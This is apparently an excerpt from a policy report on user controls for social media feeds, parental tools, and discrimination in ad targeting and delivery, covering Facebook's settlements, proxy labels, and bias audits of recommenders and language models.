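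The ten-day Compass study comes closer to showing a benefit. Among people who received prompts, content they wanted to see made up 49% of the feed and 59% of watch time, compared with 20% and 21% for the others. Barua and colleagues credit much of this to the extension itself, which regularly simulated viewing to steer YouTube and inserted and removed videos. People gained when they said what they wanted and software kept acting on it. However, fifteen people is a small sample, and YouTube itself offers no such tool.

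There is less evidence on well-being. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) argues that describing a feed in advance could encourage purposeful use, which earlier research associates with better mental health. But that association may exist partly because people who already feel well find it easier to use social media purposefully.

### Do controls shift the blame to the user?

A control can lead users to blame themselves for a bad feed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people often took responsibility when a feed didn't match their expectations, even when the setting worked at random. Someone who asks Instagram for less dieting content and keeps seeing it may decide that they worded the request badly.

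Companies can benefit from offering a control even if few people use it because, as Social Media Today remarked, an unused option quiets criticism. Settings can also give people less control than they appear to. Hsu and colleagues note that Facebook once offered a "Friends Only" option for personal data while still sharing the data with outside apps that those friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed.

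Removing the controls would not move the burden back to the company, though, because people without useful settings already improvise, for example by scrolling quickly past things they dislike. Low uptake also weakens the company's excuse. If most people never open the panel, the company's default ranking decides what they see, and the company remains responsible for it. The objection is strongest against controls whose effects nobody can check, since someone who can compare the feed before and after adjusting a control has grounds for blaming the company when nothing changes.

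### Do controls deepen narrow or harmful interests?

People who get what they ask for may see less that challenges them, and Milli and colleagues found some support for this worry. Their stated-preference feed was less partisan than the engagement feed, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. It did not significantly improve readers' opinions of their opponents.

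The result may not carry over to a full platform. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked half of them, so polite tweets from opponents may have been scarce. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without increasing people's exposure to their own side. That fix requires the operator to add its own preference to the user's. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues similarly suggest limiting how far anyone can mute a value. In the Compass study, the two groups' feeds were about equally diverse, so better-matched feeds don't have to be narrower.

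Hsu and colleagues consider a harder case, a user with an eating disorder who keeps asking for more videos about dieting and exercise. They suggest a platform might be justified in quietly ignoring the request, because the user would endorse this on reflection. Refusing openly would protect the user equally well without giving them a fake control, though it might also send them to another app. These experiments were not designed to study people who request more of something that harms them, so the size of this risk is unknown.

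### Do controls keep people online for longer?

People may find it harder to stop using a feed that matches their interests better. EMARKETER suggests that more relevant content could help Instagram, where it expects average daily use to stay at 17 minutes through 2027. Companies also have a reason to favour controls that increase use. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that companies often tie employees' performance targets to engagement, and that most platforms run no experiment for longer than a business quarter. A control that made people use an app a little less but like it more could look like a failure in a short test.

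*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) offers some field evidence, although researchers chose the rankings and users could not adjust them. Its browser extension changed the order and content of feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. Time spent fell on Facebook and Reddit and rose on X, so changing what a feed promotes can move usage in either direction. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, which also suggests that people abandon such tools quickly.

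Total time is also an incomplete measure of harm. Half an hour of videos someone asked for may be better for them than twenty minutes they regret. Compass participants said that prompts made their browsing more intentional. This is encouraging, but ten days of self-reports from a few people can't show whether a company's own version would have the same effect.

### Teenagers

A teenager's controls are often in the hands of a parent, or of nobody except the operator that set the default. Most research on teenagers covers supervision and safety tools, and few parents use the ones inside apps. The California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, reports that fewer than 1% of minors on Discord and Snapchat have a parent who uses the monitoring tools. On Instagram, fewer than 10% of teenagers' accounts had supervision switched on at the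 end of 2022. More parents use the controls built into devices, with 47% using screen-time limits on smartphones.

Parents face the same obstacles as other users, but in every app their children use. American teenagers use about 40 apps on average, and each app's parental tools work separately. Wealthier and better-connected parents are better placed to manage them. In one test that the California paper cites, 64% of Meta's safety tools for teenagers were ineffective and only 17% worked as described.

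Parents may also choose settings without fully knowing the risks their children meet online. In a 2023 Microsoft survey, 74% of teenagers said they had met an online risk in the past year, while 62% of parents thought their child had. There is little evidence that the tools help even when parents use them. A literature review cited in the California paper found only one study that compared children's online experiences before and after parents began using controls.

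Because so few families change settings, defaults have far more influence. *Personalization and Youth Online* (Hales and Hawkins, 2026) describes platforms that automatically apply stricter content filters when they identify a user as a minor. This protects teenagers whose parents never open the settings, but the platform needs data about age, and the teenager has no say in what gets filtered out.

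Hales and Hawkins give arguments for and against personalising what young people see. Teenagers are still developing the ability to recognise manipulation, which makes them more vulnerable to a feed built around their impulses. They may also gain more than adults from material that suits their age and interests. A topic control would let them ask for such material themselves, but it would depend on the judgement they are still developing.

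## How have named attributes been used to discriminate?

Users hold or share every control described so far, but advertisers have their own named controls, which sort people instead of posts. When TikTok launched its topic sliders in 2024, businesses had been choosing audiences from Facebook's menu of named interests and traits for about a decade. Their use of that menu is the longest record of what third parties do with named attributes. Some used it to target adverts for homes, jobs and credit by race.

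### How an advertiser uses a label

The platform starts with behaviour, such as the pages a person likes and the posts they comment on. It gives everyone with a similar pattern the same label and puts the label on a menu. The advertiser then picks labels to include and labels to exclude:

audience = people with an included label − people with an excluded label

Suppose a landlord with a flat to let includes "house hunting" and excludes "golf". Someone who carries both labels will never see the advert.

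Exclusion hides a listing completely, whereas a user's slider only changes how much of something they see. A wrong label also does more harm when it is used to exclude people. A user whose interest panel wrongly lists golf gets some dull videos and can delete the entry, but a renter excluded because of the same wrong label never finds out about the flat.

Facebook's explanations of its adverts don't help much in detecting discrimination. Andreou and colleagues found that the explanations named at most one of the attributes an advertiser had chosen, and only people who see an advert can ask for its explanation.

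After an advertiser chooses an audience, the platform's own model selects which people within it see the advert, so some skew can remain even if the menu contains no sensitive labels.

### ProPublica's test of "ethnic affinity"

In November 2014 Facebook began letting advertisers target people by "ethnic affinity", as The Washington Times (2016) reported. The categories included African-American, Asian-American and Hispanic. There was apparently no category for white users, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Lets Advertisers Prevent Minorities From Seeing Ads*. An advertiser who wanted a mostly white audience could get one by excluding the available categories.

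In an October 2016 test, reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom in the United States, bought an advert in Facebook's housing category and excluded users with an African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic affinity, as ATTN:'s *Here's How Facebook Could Let Advertisers Racially Discriminate* describes. US federal law prohibits racial discrimination in housing, employment and credit.

Facebook replied that ethnic affinity is not race, which it does not ask its members about. It assigned the affinity based on the pages and posts that members had liked or engaged with. When ProPublica asked why the option appeared under "Demographics", Facebook said it planned to move the option to another section, according to ProPublica's *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*.

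Facebook's distinction is accurate but does little to answer the complaint. A Black user who never liked the relevant pages would not have been excluded, and a white user who liked many of them might have been. But if most people with the label are Black, excluding the label still removes mostly Black people.

The same article, reprinted as Pacific Standard's *Facebook Is Letting Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*, compares Facebook with *The New York Times*. The newspaper ran housing adverts through a program that flagged possible code words, such as "near churches" or "close to a country club", and staff reviewed those adverts before approving them. That method works when the discrimination is in the wording, but on Facebook a landlord could publish a neutral advert and discriminate through the audience settings, which readers never see.

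On November 11, 2016, two weeks after the article appeared, *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016) reported that Facebook would stop offering ethnicity as a filter for housing, employment and credit adverts. ProPublica wrote in 2022 that it and other researchers had kept finding problems for years, even as Facebook promised to fix them. The Markup's *Facebook Got Rid of Racial Ad Categories. Or Did It?* (2021) calls the company's response largely piecemeal and notes Facebook's long-standing position that advertisers, not the company, are responsible for obeying civil rights law.

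Under pressure from Washington state, Facebook promised in July 2018 to remove discriminatory targeting tools. The agreement went beyond race and religion to cover disability, national origin, sexual orientation and military status, according to The Verge Today. A month later the company said it would remove thousands more targeting options for all kinds of advertising.

### The settlements of 2019 and 2022

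Facebook argued that only advertisers were responsible, but the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) brought a case against the company itself. The dates below come from the US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) and its case page for *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 13, 2018 | A HUD official files a complaint about Facebook's housing adverts |
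| March 28, 2019 | HUD formally charges Facebook with discrimination |
| March 29, 2019 | Facebook's settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups takes its final form |
| June 21, 2022 | The Justice Department sues the company, by then called Meta, and files a settlement the same day |
| June 27, 2022 | A federal court approves the settlement |
| December 31, 2022 | Deadline for Meta to change how it delivers housing adverts |
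| January 9, 2023 | The department announces that the two sides have agreed on targets for the new system |
| June 27, 2026 | The four-year term ends |

Under its 2019 settlement with the civil rights groups, Meta could no longer offer housing advertisers any targeting option that directly describes a protected group or is "semantically or conceptually related to" one. The protected characteristics under the Fair Housing Act are race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin. Meta also had to look for housing adverts that advertisers had not declared as such. From December 2019 it published active housing adverts in a searchable library, where people could find homes that advertisers had not chosen to show them.

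In 2019 Facebook also replaced a tool called Lookalike Audiences for these adverts. An advertiser supplied a list of people, such as current customers, and Facebook found others who resembled them. The replacement, Special Ad Audiences, worked similarly under tighter rules. Neither tool needed a named attribute. If a landlord's tenants were nearly all white, a search for similar people could well have produced a mostly white audience without anyone choosing a race.

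The 2022 settlement ended Special Ad Audiences for housing. Meta chose to end them for employment and credit too, according to Cormican (2022), in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*. For four years, the settlement also required Meta to submit each new targeting option for housing adverts to the Justice Department, which had 30 days to object. If they could not agree, Meta needed a court's approval to add the option.

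The settlement's other main requirement was the Variance Reduction System. It compares the people an advertiser's settings allow to see a housing advert with the people who do see it, and tries to reduce differences by sex and estimated race. Meta volunteered to apply the system to employment and credit adverts too (Ebadolahi, 2025, *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*). The system covers adverts that the advertiser has identified as housing, employment or credit adverts.

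*Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* describes the lawsuit as the department's first challenge to algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act. The penalty was trivial for a company of Meta's size, and the four years of outside supervision mattered more. That supervision depended on the parties agreeing on targets for the new system, since the agreement would otherwise have lapsed at the end of 2022.

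### What happened when the term ended

In January 2023, the Justice Department said in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* that court oversight would run until June 27, 2026. Neither side appears to have announced an extension or said whether the Variance Reduction System is still running.

The settlement's orders bound Meta only during the term, which has ended. The settlement no longer requires Meta to get the department's approval to add a targeting option or to file a report every four months. The department's promise not to sue Meta over the same issues has also ended.

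Guidehouse, the independent reviewer, issued five reports between June 2023 and October 2024 and updated the last one in December 2024. The department's case page lists no later reports, but the department last updated it on January 21, 2025, so the reviews may have continued.

Meta's published rules for housing, employment and finance adverts barely changed between June 28 and August 1, 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' policies, found that Meta had modified only two of the page's 39 sentences, one of them just to delete the stray words "Play Icon". A clause that ConductAtlas recorded on July 9 still required advertisers in these categories to identify themselves and use restricted targeting.

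Meta limits or withholds targeting by age, gender and postal code, along with exclusions, lookalike audiences and saved audiences, according to the wording that ConductAtlas preserves. These restrictions apply in the United States, Canada and certain European countries. In January 2025, Meta extended its credit category to financial products and services in general.

The labels did not return to the housing menu in the first five weeks after the supervision ended. But Meta can now change its policy without asking the department. Outsiders can track the wording of the rules, as ConductAtlas does, but they can't see whether the system behind them still works as it did under review.

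### The European Commission's campaign on X

Governments regulate ad targeting by named attributes, but they have also bought it. In September 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, ran ads on X for its proposed law on child sexual abuse material. Critics call the proposal "chat control" because they fear it would undermine encrypted messaging.

The campaign reached adult X users in certain member states, including the Netherlands. The Commission narrowed the audience further with its own list of keywords, which it used to include or exclude users who had interacted with posts containing them. It also targeted people whose interests resembled those of selected accounts. Some keywords referred to political parties, politicians, nationalist or Eurosceptic opinions and religious beliefs, according to the *Annual Report 2024* (2025) of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS),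 which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

A Dutch citizen complained in November 2023 with the help of noyb, a privacy non-profit. According to noyb, the excluded terms included "brexit", "Christian", "Marine Le Pen", "Giorgia Meloni" and "Alternative für Deutschland", a German far-right party. Noyb argues that the Commission wanted to reach liberal and left-wing users and avoid conservative ones. A Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2023) that the Commission was reviewing the campaign and regularly updated its guidance to social media staff.

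In October 2024, the EDPS shared its preliminary view that the campaign was illegal, and it issued its decision on December 13, according to noyb's *C073-01 European Commission*. The Commission had argued that informing the public about proposed laws was part of its job. The EDPS found that this did not give the Commission a valid legal basis for using the complainant's data, including data on political opinions and religious beliefs. Because the campaign was over, the EDPS issued a reprimand. noyb had also filed a complaint against X with the Dutch data protection authority.

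The case differs from Facebook's in two ways that matter for the design of controls. The people excluded missed an advert for a law that would affect them as much as anyone else, not a chance at a home or a job. The advertiser was also a public body. If noyb is right about the motive, it was choosing which citizens to persuade based on their politics, and those it left out could not easily have known.

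Second, the Commission wrote its own keywords. The American settlements dealt with a fixed menu, where a regulator can review each option and remove it. When buyers can type any word, regulators have no list to approve in advance. Free typing makes Instagram's requests more useful to users than TikTok's fixed sliders, but it also makes misuse by buyers harder to prevent.

### How a harmless label stands in for a group

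A campaign that excludes everyone who interacts with the word "Brexit" will probably lose more Eurosceptics than other people, even though journalists and voters from both sides of the British referendum post about it. The word works as a proxy for political opinion. A proxy is a harmless-looking variable that can stand in for a sensitive attribute because the two are correlated. "Near churches" could work the same way in a housing advert.

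An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. A city has 10,000 Facebook users, of whom 3,000 are Hispanic. The available labels include a local radio station and a supermarket chain, and an outsider could not infer ethnicity from either name. The radio label applies to 60% of the Hispanic users and 5% of the others. Among users without the radio label, the supermarket label applies to 50% of the Hispanic users and 10% of the others.

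| Advertiser's setting | Hispanic users reached | Other users reached | Hispanic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 3,000 | 7,000 | 30% |
| Exclude the radio station | 1,200 | 6,650 | 15% |
| Exclude both | 600 | 5,985 | 9% |
| Include only the radio station | 1,800 | 350 | 84% |

Two exclusions remove 80% of the Hispanic users from a landlord's audience and less than 15% of the others. The landlord has never typed the word "Hispanic", and Facebook doesn't need to know anyone's ethnicity. The landlord may not have intended to discriminate. Someone who excludes the radio station because its listeners rarely answered earlier adverts gets the same audience as someone who excludes it out of prejudice.

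Interest labels can easily act as proxies for ethnicity because they record taste, which depends partly on where people live, the language they speak at home and whom they grew up with. The features that recommenders learn raise the same concern. If an operator let advertisers buy audiences by sparse autoencoder feature, a feature labelled "local radio" could split people along ethnic lines even though its label doesn't mention ethnicity.

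The last row of the table shows why banning exclusions would not solve the problem. Including one label can leave out nearly everyone without it.

The 2019 and 2022 settlements were weak against proxies because they tested options by name. An option was prohibited if its name described a protected group or appeared to be associated with one. That test would exclude "Hispanic culture" and probably "Spanish-language television", but not a radio station with a bland name. Meta also made the initial decision about which names were prohibited.

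As a stronger test, an operator could compare the share of each group that carries a label and withdraw any label with too wide a gap. It would need to know or estimate which group people belong to, so a company that refuses to handle sensitive attributes at all cannot detect labels that act as proxies for them. Under the 2022 settlement, Meta proposed to estimate race and ethnicity from surnames and home areas, and to use the results only in aggregate.

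### The case for targeting by attribute

Attribute targeting has legitimate uses. A shop that sells hair products for Black customers doesn't want to pay to reach everyone in the city, and a small minority-owned business can least afford the waste. A clinic that screens for sickle cell disease, which is more common in people of African descent, can help more people on the same budget by reaching them directly. An engineering firm with few women on its staff may want more women to see its vacancies.

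Companies have made a commercial version of this argument. ATTN: describes exclusions as a way for advertisers to test their marketing strategies, and film advertisers used Facebook's affinity groups to promote movies. Meta stopped carrying political adverts in the EU on October 6, 2025. It blamed new targeting rules and warned that people would see "less relevant content" (Meta, *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU*, 2025).

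The argument is strongest for ordinary products. A white user who never sees the hair advert loses very little and can still walk into the shop. It is weaker for homes, jobs and loans, because these are limited and hearing about one early can decide who gets it. Showing an advert for engineering jobs only to women keeps men from hearing about those jobs, even if the reason is good. A firm that wants more women to apply could run a campaign open to everyone and add outreach aimed at women.

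If a clinic does health outreach by showing an advert only to people whom the platform associates with an illness, the clinic also learns that anyone who clicks on it probably has that label. A charity may handle this knowledge responsibly, but a seller of quack remedies can buy the same audience. Both would use the same settings, so the platform can't tell good motives from bad ones by the settings alone. Checking who the buyer is and what they are selling would help, though it takes more work than offering a menu.

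Operators can also control who sees an advert separately from which version they see. In October 2026 Meta opened a test that lets advertisers choose an age range and gender for each creative (a version of an advert's images and text). According to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's per-creative audiences force ad sets to stay open to all genders*, the wider group of adverts must stay open to all genders and at least to ages 25 to 65. In principle, a recruiter could show women a version with a picture of a female engineer and show men another version for the same vacancy. But Meta has not explained how its delivery system treats these choices. If it treats them as strict limits, an advertiser could still exclude women by making only one version and aiming it at men.

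Ebadolahi recommends that platforms ask people for their preferences about adverts for economic opportunities and act on the answers, instead of deciding for themselves what is relevant. Someone who asked for engineering vacancies would then get them without the platform guessing their sex or race. This would work well for people who already know what they are looking for, but it would miss women who have never considered engineering, even though they are among the people the recruiter most wants to reach.

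## Does removing a demographic control remove the bias?

The settlements over Facebook's housing adverts removed advertisers' demographic targeting options. But the platform kept its models, which learn from behaviour that often differs between groups. Several studies have tested how much bias remains when nobody sets a demographic control, and whether an operator can remove it from inside the model.

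### Gender features in a model that never saw gender

A recommender can pick up something close to gender from shopping records alone. Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, trained a simple recommender on part of Amazon Fashion, a dataset of about nine million product ratings. The model learned a 20-number embedding for each product from who had rated what, without seeing product names or categories.

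The researchers then split the product embeddings into 50 features with a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder. This type of autoencoder has to rebuild each embedding from the first 5 features alone, then from the first 10, and so on up to all 50. This keeps the early features broad, which is meant to reduce absorption, where a general feature fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover. A language model labeled each feature after reading the 25 products that activated it most strongly. Six of the 50 features responded to women's clothing, lingerie, dresses or shoes.

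The researchers tested these six features by multiplying them by 1.5 or by 0.5 for 50 randomly chosen users and looking at each user's top 50 recommendations. Women's products normally made up 53% of the lists, compared with 54% when the researchers amplified the features and 52% when they suppressed them. Suppression brought fewer bras and flat shoes and more jeans and athletic wear. About 97% of each list stayed the same.

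One percentage point of a 50-item list is half a product, so few customers would notice. The study doesn't test whether a gap that small could be chance, or compare it with the effect of changing six other features. The recommender was tiny and predicted poorly, with only about 0.1% of its top-ten recommendations matching a choice the researchers had held back. Such features are also easiest to find in fashion, since shops already divide clothing into women's and men's.

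A more basic limit is that the 53% counts women's products, and recommending many dresses to a customer who buys dresses isn't evidence of bias. The study had no data on customers' gender, so it can't show whether a woman and a man with the same history would get different recommendations.

Even so, the model learned the women's features without any gender or category information. An operator that deleted a "women's clothing" slider, or never offered one, would still have a recommender that distinguishes women's clothing from other products.

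### Suppressing gender inside a language model

FairGap, a benchmark from August 2026 (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, *Fair on the Surface?*), tests language models' recommendations for bias. Each request lists up to 20 films, books or games that a person liked and asks for ten more. The requests come in pairs that are identical except for one sentence about the person's gender ("The user is a woman" or "The user is a man"), age (20s or 50s) or race (Black or white). The researchers tested models from six open-weight families.

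They measured the difference between the two lists on a scale from 0 (the same titles in the same order) to 1 (no titles in common), with more weight on the top of the list. Averaged over the six models, the differences were large:

| Cue changed | Films | Books | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Age | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Race | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.41 |

Some of this may occur because language models can react to any change in wording. FairGap does not compare it with the effect of a harmless change, such as adding a sentence about the user's favourite drink. In one model, writing "a 25-year-old" and "a 55-year-old" instead of "in their 20s" and "in their 50s" cut the difference for films from 0.62 to 0.47.

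Lu and colleagues also measured how far the cue moved the model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers, much like an embedding. The internal difference is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two states, so it is 0 when they point the same way. They then tried to remove gender from the state in two Qwen models. They averaged the states for the "woman" prompts, subtracted the average for the "man" prompts and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a gender direction v. For each prompt they replaced the state h with

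h − (h · v) v

The dot product h · v measures the state's component along the gender direction, and the subtraction removes that component. This was done at the five layers where the two averages differed most.

| Model and items | Internal difference, before → after | Difference between lists, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.0032 → 0.0019 | 0.38 → 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.0068 → 0.0009 | 0.40 → 0.50 |
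| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.0011 → 0.0001 | 0.36 → 0.76 |

The internal difference fell in all three tests, by a factor of almost eight in the last, but each time the recommendations for women and men moved further apart.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the gender direction is only one cause of the differences between the lists, so deleting it may redistribute the effect or destabilize the model. This is plausible because the word "woman" was still in the prompt, and the other layers could still use it. A model can also encode gender in ways that no single direction captures.

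Deleting a gender direction could widen the gap between men's and women's scores, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the word "woman" raises a romantic film's score by 0.5 through the gender direction and lowers it by 0.4 through a later layer that reads the word again, while the word "man" does the reverse. The film then scores +0.1 for women and −0.1 for men, a gap of 0.2. Deleting only the gender direction removes the effect that had mostly cancelled out the later layer's, so the scores become −0.4 and +0.4 and the gap grows to 0.8.

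Deleting the direction may also remove information about taste, since the two probably overlap. That would put the model in a state unlike those that occurred in training. The model generates its list one title at a time, so a small disturbance to the first title can change the rest. The study doesn't report whether the lists were still good recommendations after the change.

An audit that looks only at recommendations can miss changes inside the model. For one film viewer, changing the age cue barely altered the list (a difference of 0.11) but moved the internal state by 0.024. For another, the two lists had no titles in common, though the internal state moved by only 0.003. Across users, the correlation between differences in the internal state and differences in the lists averaged only 0.04 to 0.22, depending on the cue and the type of item. A hidden difference harms nobody while the lists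 stay the same, but it could affect recommendations later if the operator changes the prompt or the catalogue. FairGap doesn't test whether that happens.

An audit of only the model's internals would be more misleading here. It would show an almost eightfold improvement after the change to Qwen3-32B, even though the films recommended to women and men became less similar. Internal measurements also depend on where researchers take them. In one model, the internal difference for gender was 0.04 at the cue, 0.007 at the end of the prompt and less than 0.0001 when averaged over the whole prompt. An operator that can run only one kind of audit should check the recommendations, because those are what people receive.

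### Adverts that skew without a demographic setting

Researchers had found the same problem in advertising years earlier. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) showed that Facebook could deliver an advert unevenly even when the advertiser had chosen a broad audience. The advert's content and budget both contributed to the skew.

The auction that decides which advert a person sees makes this easy to understand. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give Meta's formula:

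total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the model's prediction of how likely a person is to click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. Suppose a job advert has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.05. If the model predicts that 2% of women and 1.5% of men will click, the advert is worth 0.25 for women (10 × 0.02 + 0.05) and 0.20 for men (10 × 0.015 + 0.05). Against a rival advert worth 0.22 for both, it wins every auction for women and loses every auction for men, so a difference of half a percentage point in predicted clicks produces an all-female audience.

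Budget can have a similar effect. If other advertisers bid more for women, an advertiser with little money will mostly reach men.

Removing protected traits from audience-building tools didn't remove the bias either. Sapiezynski and colleagues audited Special Ad Audiences, a tool Facebook introduced after its 2019 settlement. According to Imana and colleagues' summary, the demographic bias persisted, probably because shared behaviour correlates with race, age and sex, just as purchases correlated with women's products in the fashion model.

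In earlier work, Imana and colleagues also tested adverts for jobs and education. They ran adverts for different opportunities at the same time, targeted at the same audience, so they could attribute any difference in who saw them to the platform. They concluded that the skew they found may break anti-discrimination laws.

Two European equality bodies reached a firmer conclusion in 2025. On February 18, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender when it showed job adverts to Dutch Facebook users, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. A rule discriminates indirectly when it puts a group at a disadvantage without mentioning that group.

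The Clara Wichmann Foundation, a Dutch women's rights organisation, brought the case with the campaign group Global Witness. Facebook showed Global Witness's test adverts for mechanic jobs mostly to men, according to a CNN report on the Texas broadcaster KVIA's website. HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* reports that women made up 79% of the audience for the preschool job adverts. Global Witness found similar patterns in France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa.

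The institute put the burden of proof on the operator, and Meta lost because it had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm, according to *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025). Facebook's long-standing argument that advertisers are responsible doesn't work in a case like this, because no advertiser had asked for a mostly female audience.

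France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, also found indirect sex discrimination in a ruling of October 10, 2025. It recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make sure job adverts are non-discriminatory (NDTV, *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*). Meta rejected the ruling the following month (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

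### Correcting the skew after it appears

In the United States, the Variance Reduction System that Meta built under the 2022 settlement tries to correct delivery while an advert is running. For each group in the audience that the advertiser's settings allow, it works out the group's share of all advert showings over the past 30 days, then compares this with the group's share of the housing advert's own showings:

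gap = ½ × the sum over groups of | expected share − actual share |

Suppose men and women should each get 50% of the showings, but men get 40% and women 60%. The gap is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so a tenth of the showings would have to move from women to men.

When the gap is too wide, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular viewers. The component that chooses the change receives the latest measured gap and an embedding that summarises the viewer, but not the viewer's race or sex. It predicts which change would narrow the gap. The correction therefore relies on traces of race and sex in the embeddings.

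The system met its targets by the official measure. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024. The table shows the share of housing adverts with more than 1,000 showings that stayed within each limit.

| Limit on the gap | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

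Nearly a third of these adverts had a racial gap of more than 5%, yet Meta passed comfortably. Guidehouse also calculated its figures from totals that Meta supplied, so it could check the arithmetic but had little way to check the data.

Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test with adverts of their own. They bought 36 pairs of identical adverts for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They declared only one advert in each pair as housing, which switches the system on. The audiences were half Black and half white. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the racial gap was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them the system brought it below 5%. In the other 18 pairs, which measured sex, the gap was already below 5% without the system in 15.

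The researchers couldn't see Meta's expected shares, so they estimated them by averaging the shares for adverts with the system switched on. This may make those adverts look closer to the target than they were. But the change in the hair advert's audience doesn't depend on the estimate. Black users received 60% to 65% of its showings without the system and 43% to 44% with it.

With Meta's correction system on, adverts reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.02%. In four of six tests with the hair advert, both of the groups being compared saw it less. Researchers call this levelling down, because the groups become more equal without anyone gaining. Imana and colleagues tried an alternative that splits the advert's budget, and it reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. The loss of reach therefore comes from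 Meta's design and isn't an inevitable result of making delivery fairer.

The system also had much less effect on employment and credit adverts, two categories that Meta had added voluntarily, without a court requiring it. When the researchers declared the hair advert as either one, Black users still received 55% to 60% of the showings.

The official measure also has loopholes. It counts showings instead of people, so an advert that reaches 100 men once each and one woman 100 times would score as equal. It also gives every advert the same weight, whatever its size. Using data on political adverts as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that a platform could meet the 81% target while leaving out the largest 19% of adverts, which received 79% of all showings. They had no evidence that Meta does this. All these results date from before court oversight ended in June 2026.

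### Profiling of minors on TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets a stricter rule for age, banning platforms from showing minors adverts based on profiling. *The DSA's Blind Spot* tested TikTok's compliance in December 2025 with pairs of scripted accounts in Germany. One account in each pair had a stated age of 16 or 17, and the other 20 or 21. Both had the same gender and the same single interest (beauty, fitness or gaming), and they ran side by side for an hour a day over ten days.

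TikTok appeared to follow the rule for the adverts it sells. The adult's fitness account saw 301 of them and the minor's saw none. The adult's gaming account saw 208 and the minor's saw 7. The minor's beauty account saw more than the adult's, 21 compared with 6, but only one of those 21 was about beauty.

The DSA counts something as an advert only if the platform is paid to promote it. Much of the marketing on TikTok falls outside that definition, because brands promote their products on their own accounts or pay creators to do it. The three minors' accounts saw 237 such videos, and only 14 carried the label that TikTok provides for them. The videos matched the account's interest 92% of the time for beauty, 89% for fitness and 93% for gaming. On minors' accounts with other interests, those topics made up 6%, 5% and 0% of such videos.

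This is weaker evidence of deliberate targeting than it looks. The accounts watched, liked and saved every video on their topic, so the recommender would be expected to send more, commercial or not. The audit doesn't compare these match rates with those of ordinary videos. Adults' accounts also had high match rates, between 64% and 92%, so TikTok wasn't singling out minors. The exact percentages matter less than the size of the gap, because the audit used three pairs of accounts, with one interest each, and a model that classified about 90% of a checked sample correctly.

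The cause makes little difference to a 16-year-old. The law removed profiling from one channel, but the feed delivered marketing matched to the same interests through another.

### Measuring bias requires the attribute

Calculating these gaps and detecting proxy labels depend on knowing who belongs to which group, but privacy rules and company policies discourage keeping that information. According to Guidehouse, Meta's user database contains neither self-reported nor inferred race.

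Meta's estimates from surname and home area come from a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which starts with the racial mix of people who share a surname and adjusts it for the area:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is twice as likely as a white American to live in a given area. Someone with that surname in that area then has a 67% chance of being Black. Meta's threshold is 50%, so it would count this person as Black. Meta also adds random noise to the group totals so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them.

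These protections make the measurement less exact. Guidehouse tested them on artificial data and found that the size of the gap depended on the 50% threshold and that the noise could also change it. It concluded that neither problem changed its verdict on Meta. A company could still get a better result by choosing a convenient threshold, so somebody outside the company has to approve the choice.

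Outside researchers face the same difficulty. Imana and colleagues could build balanced audiences because North Carolina publishes a voter list that includes race, which few places do. FairGap avoided the problem by writing the attribute into the prompt.

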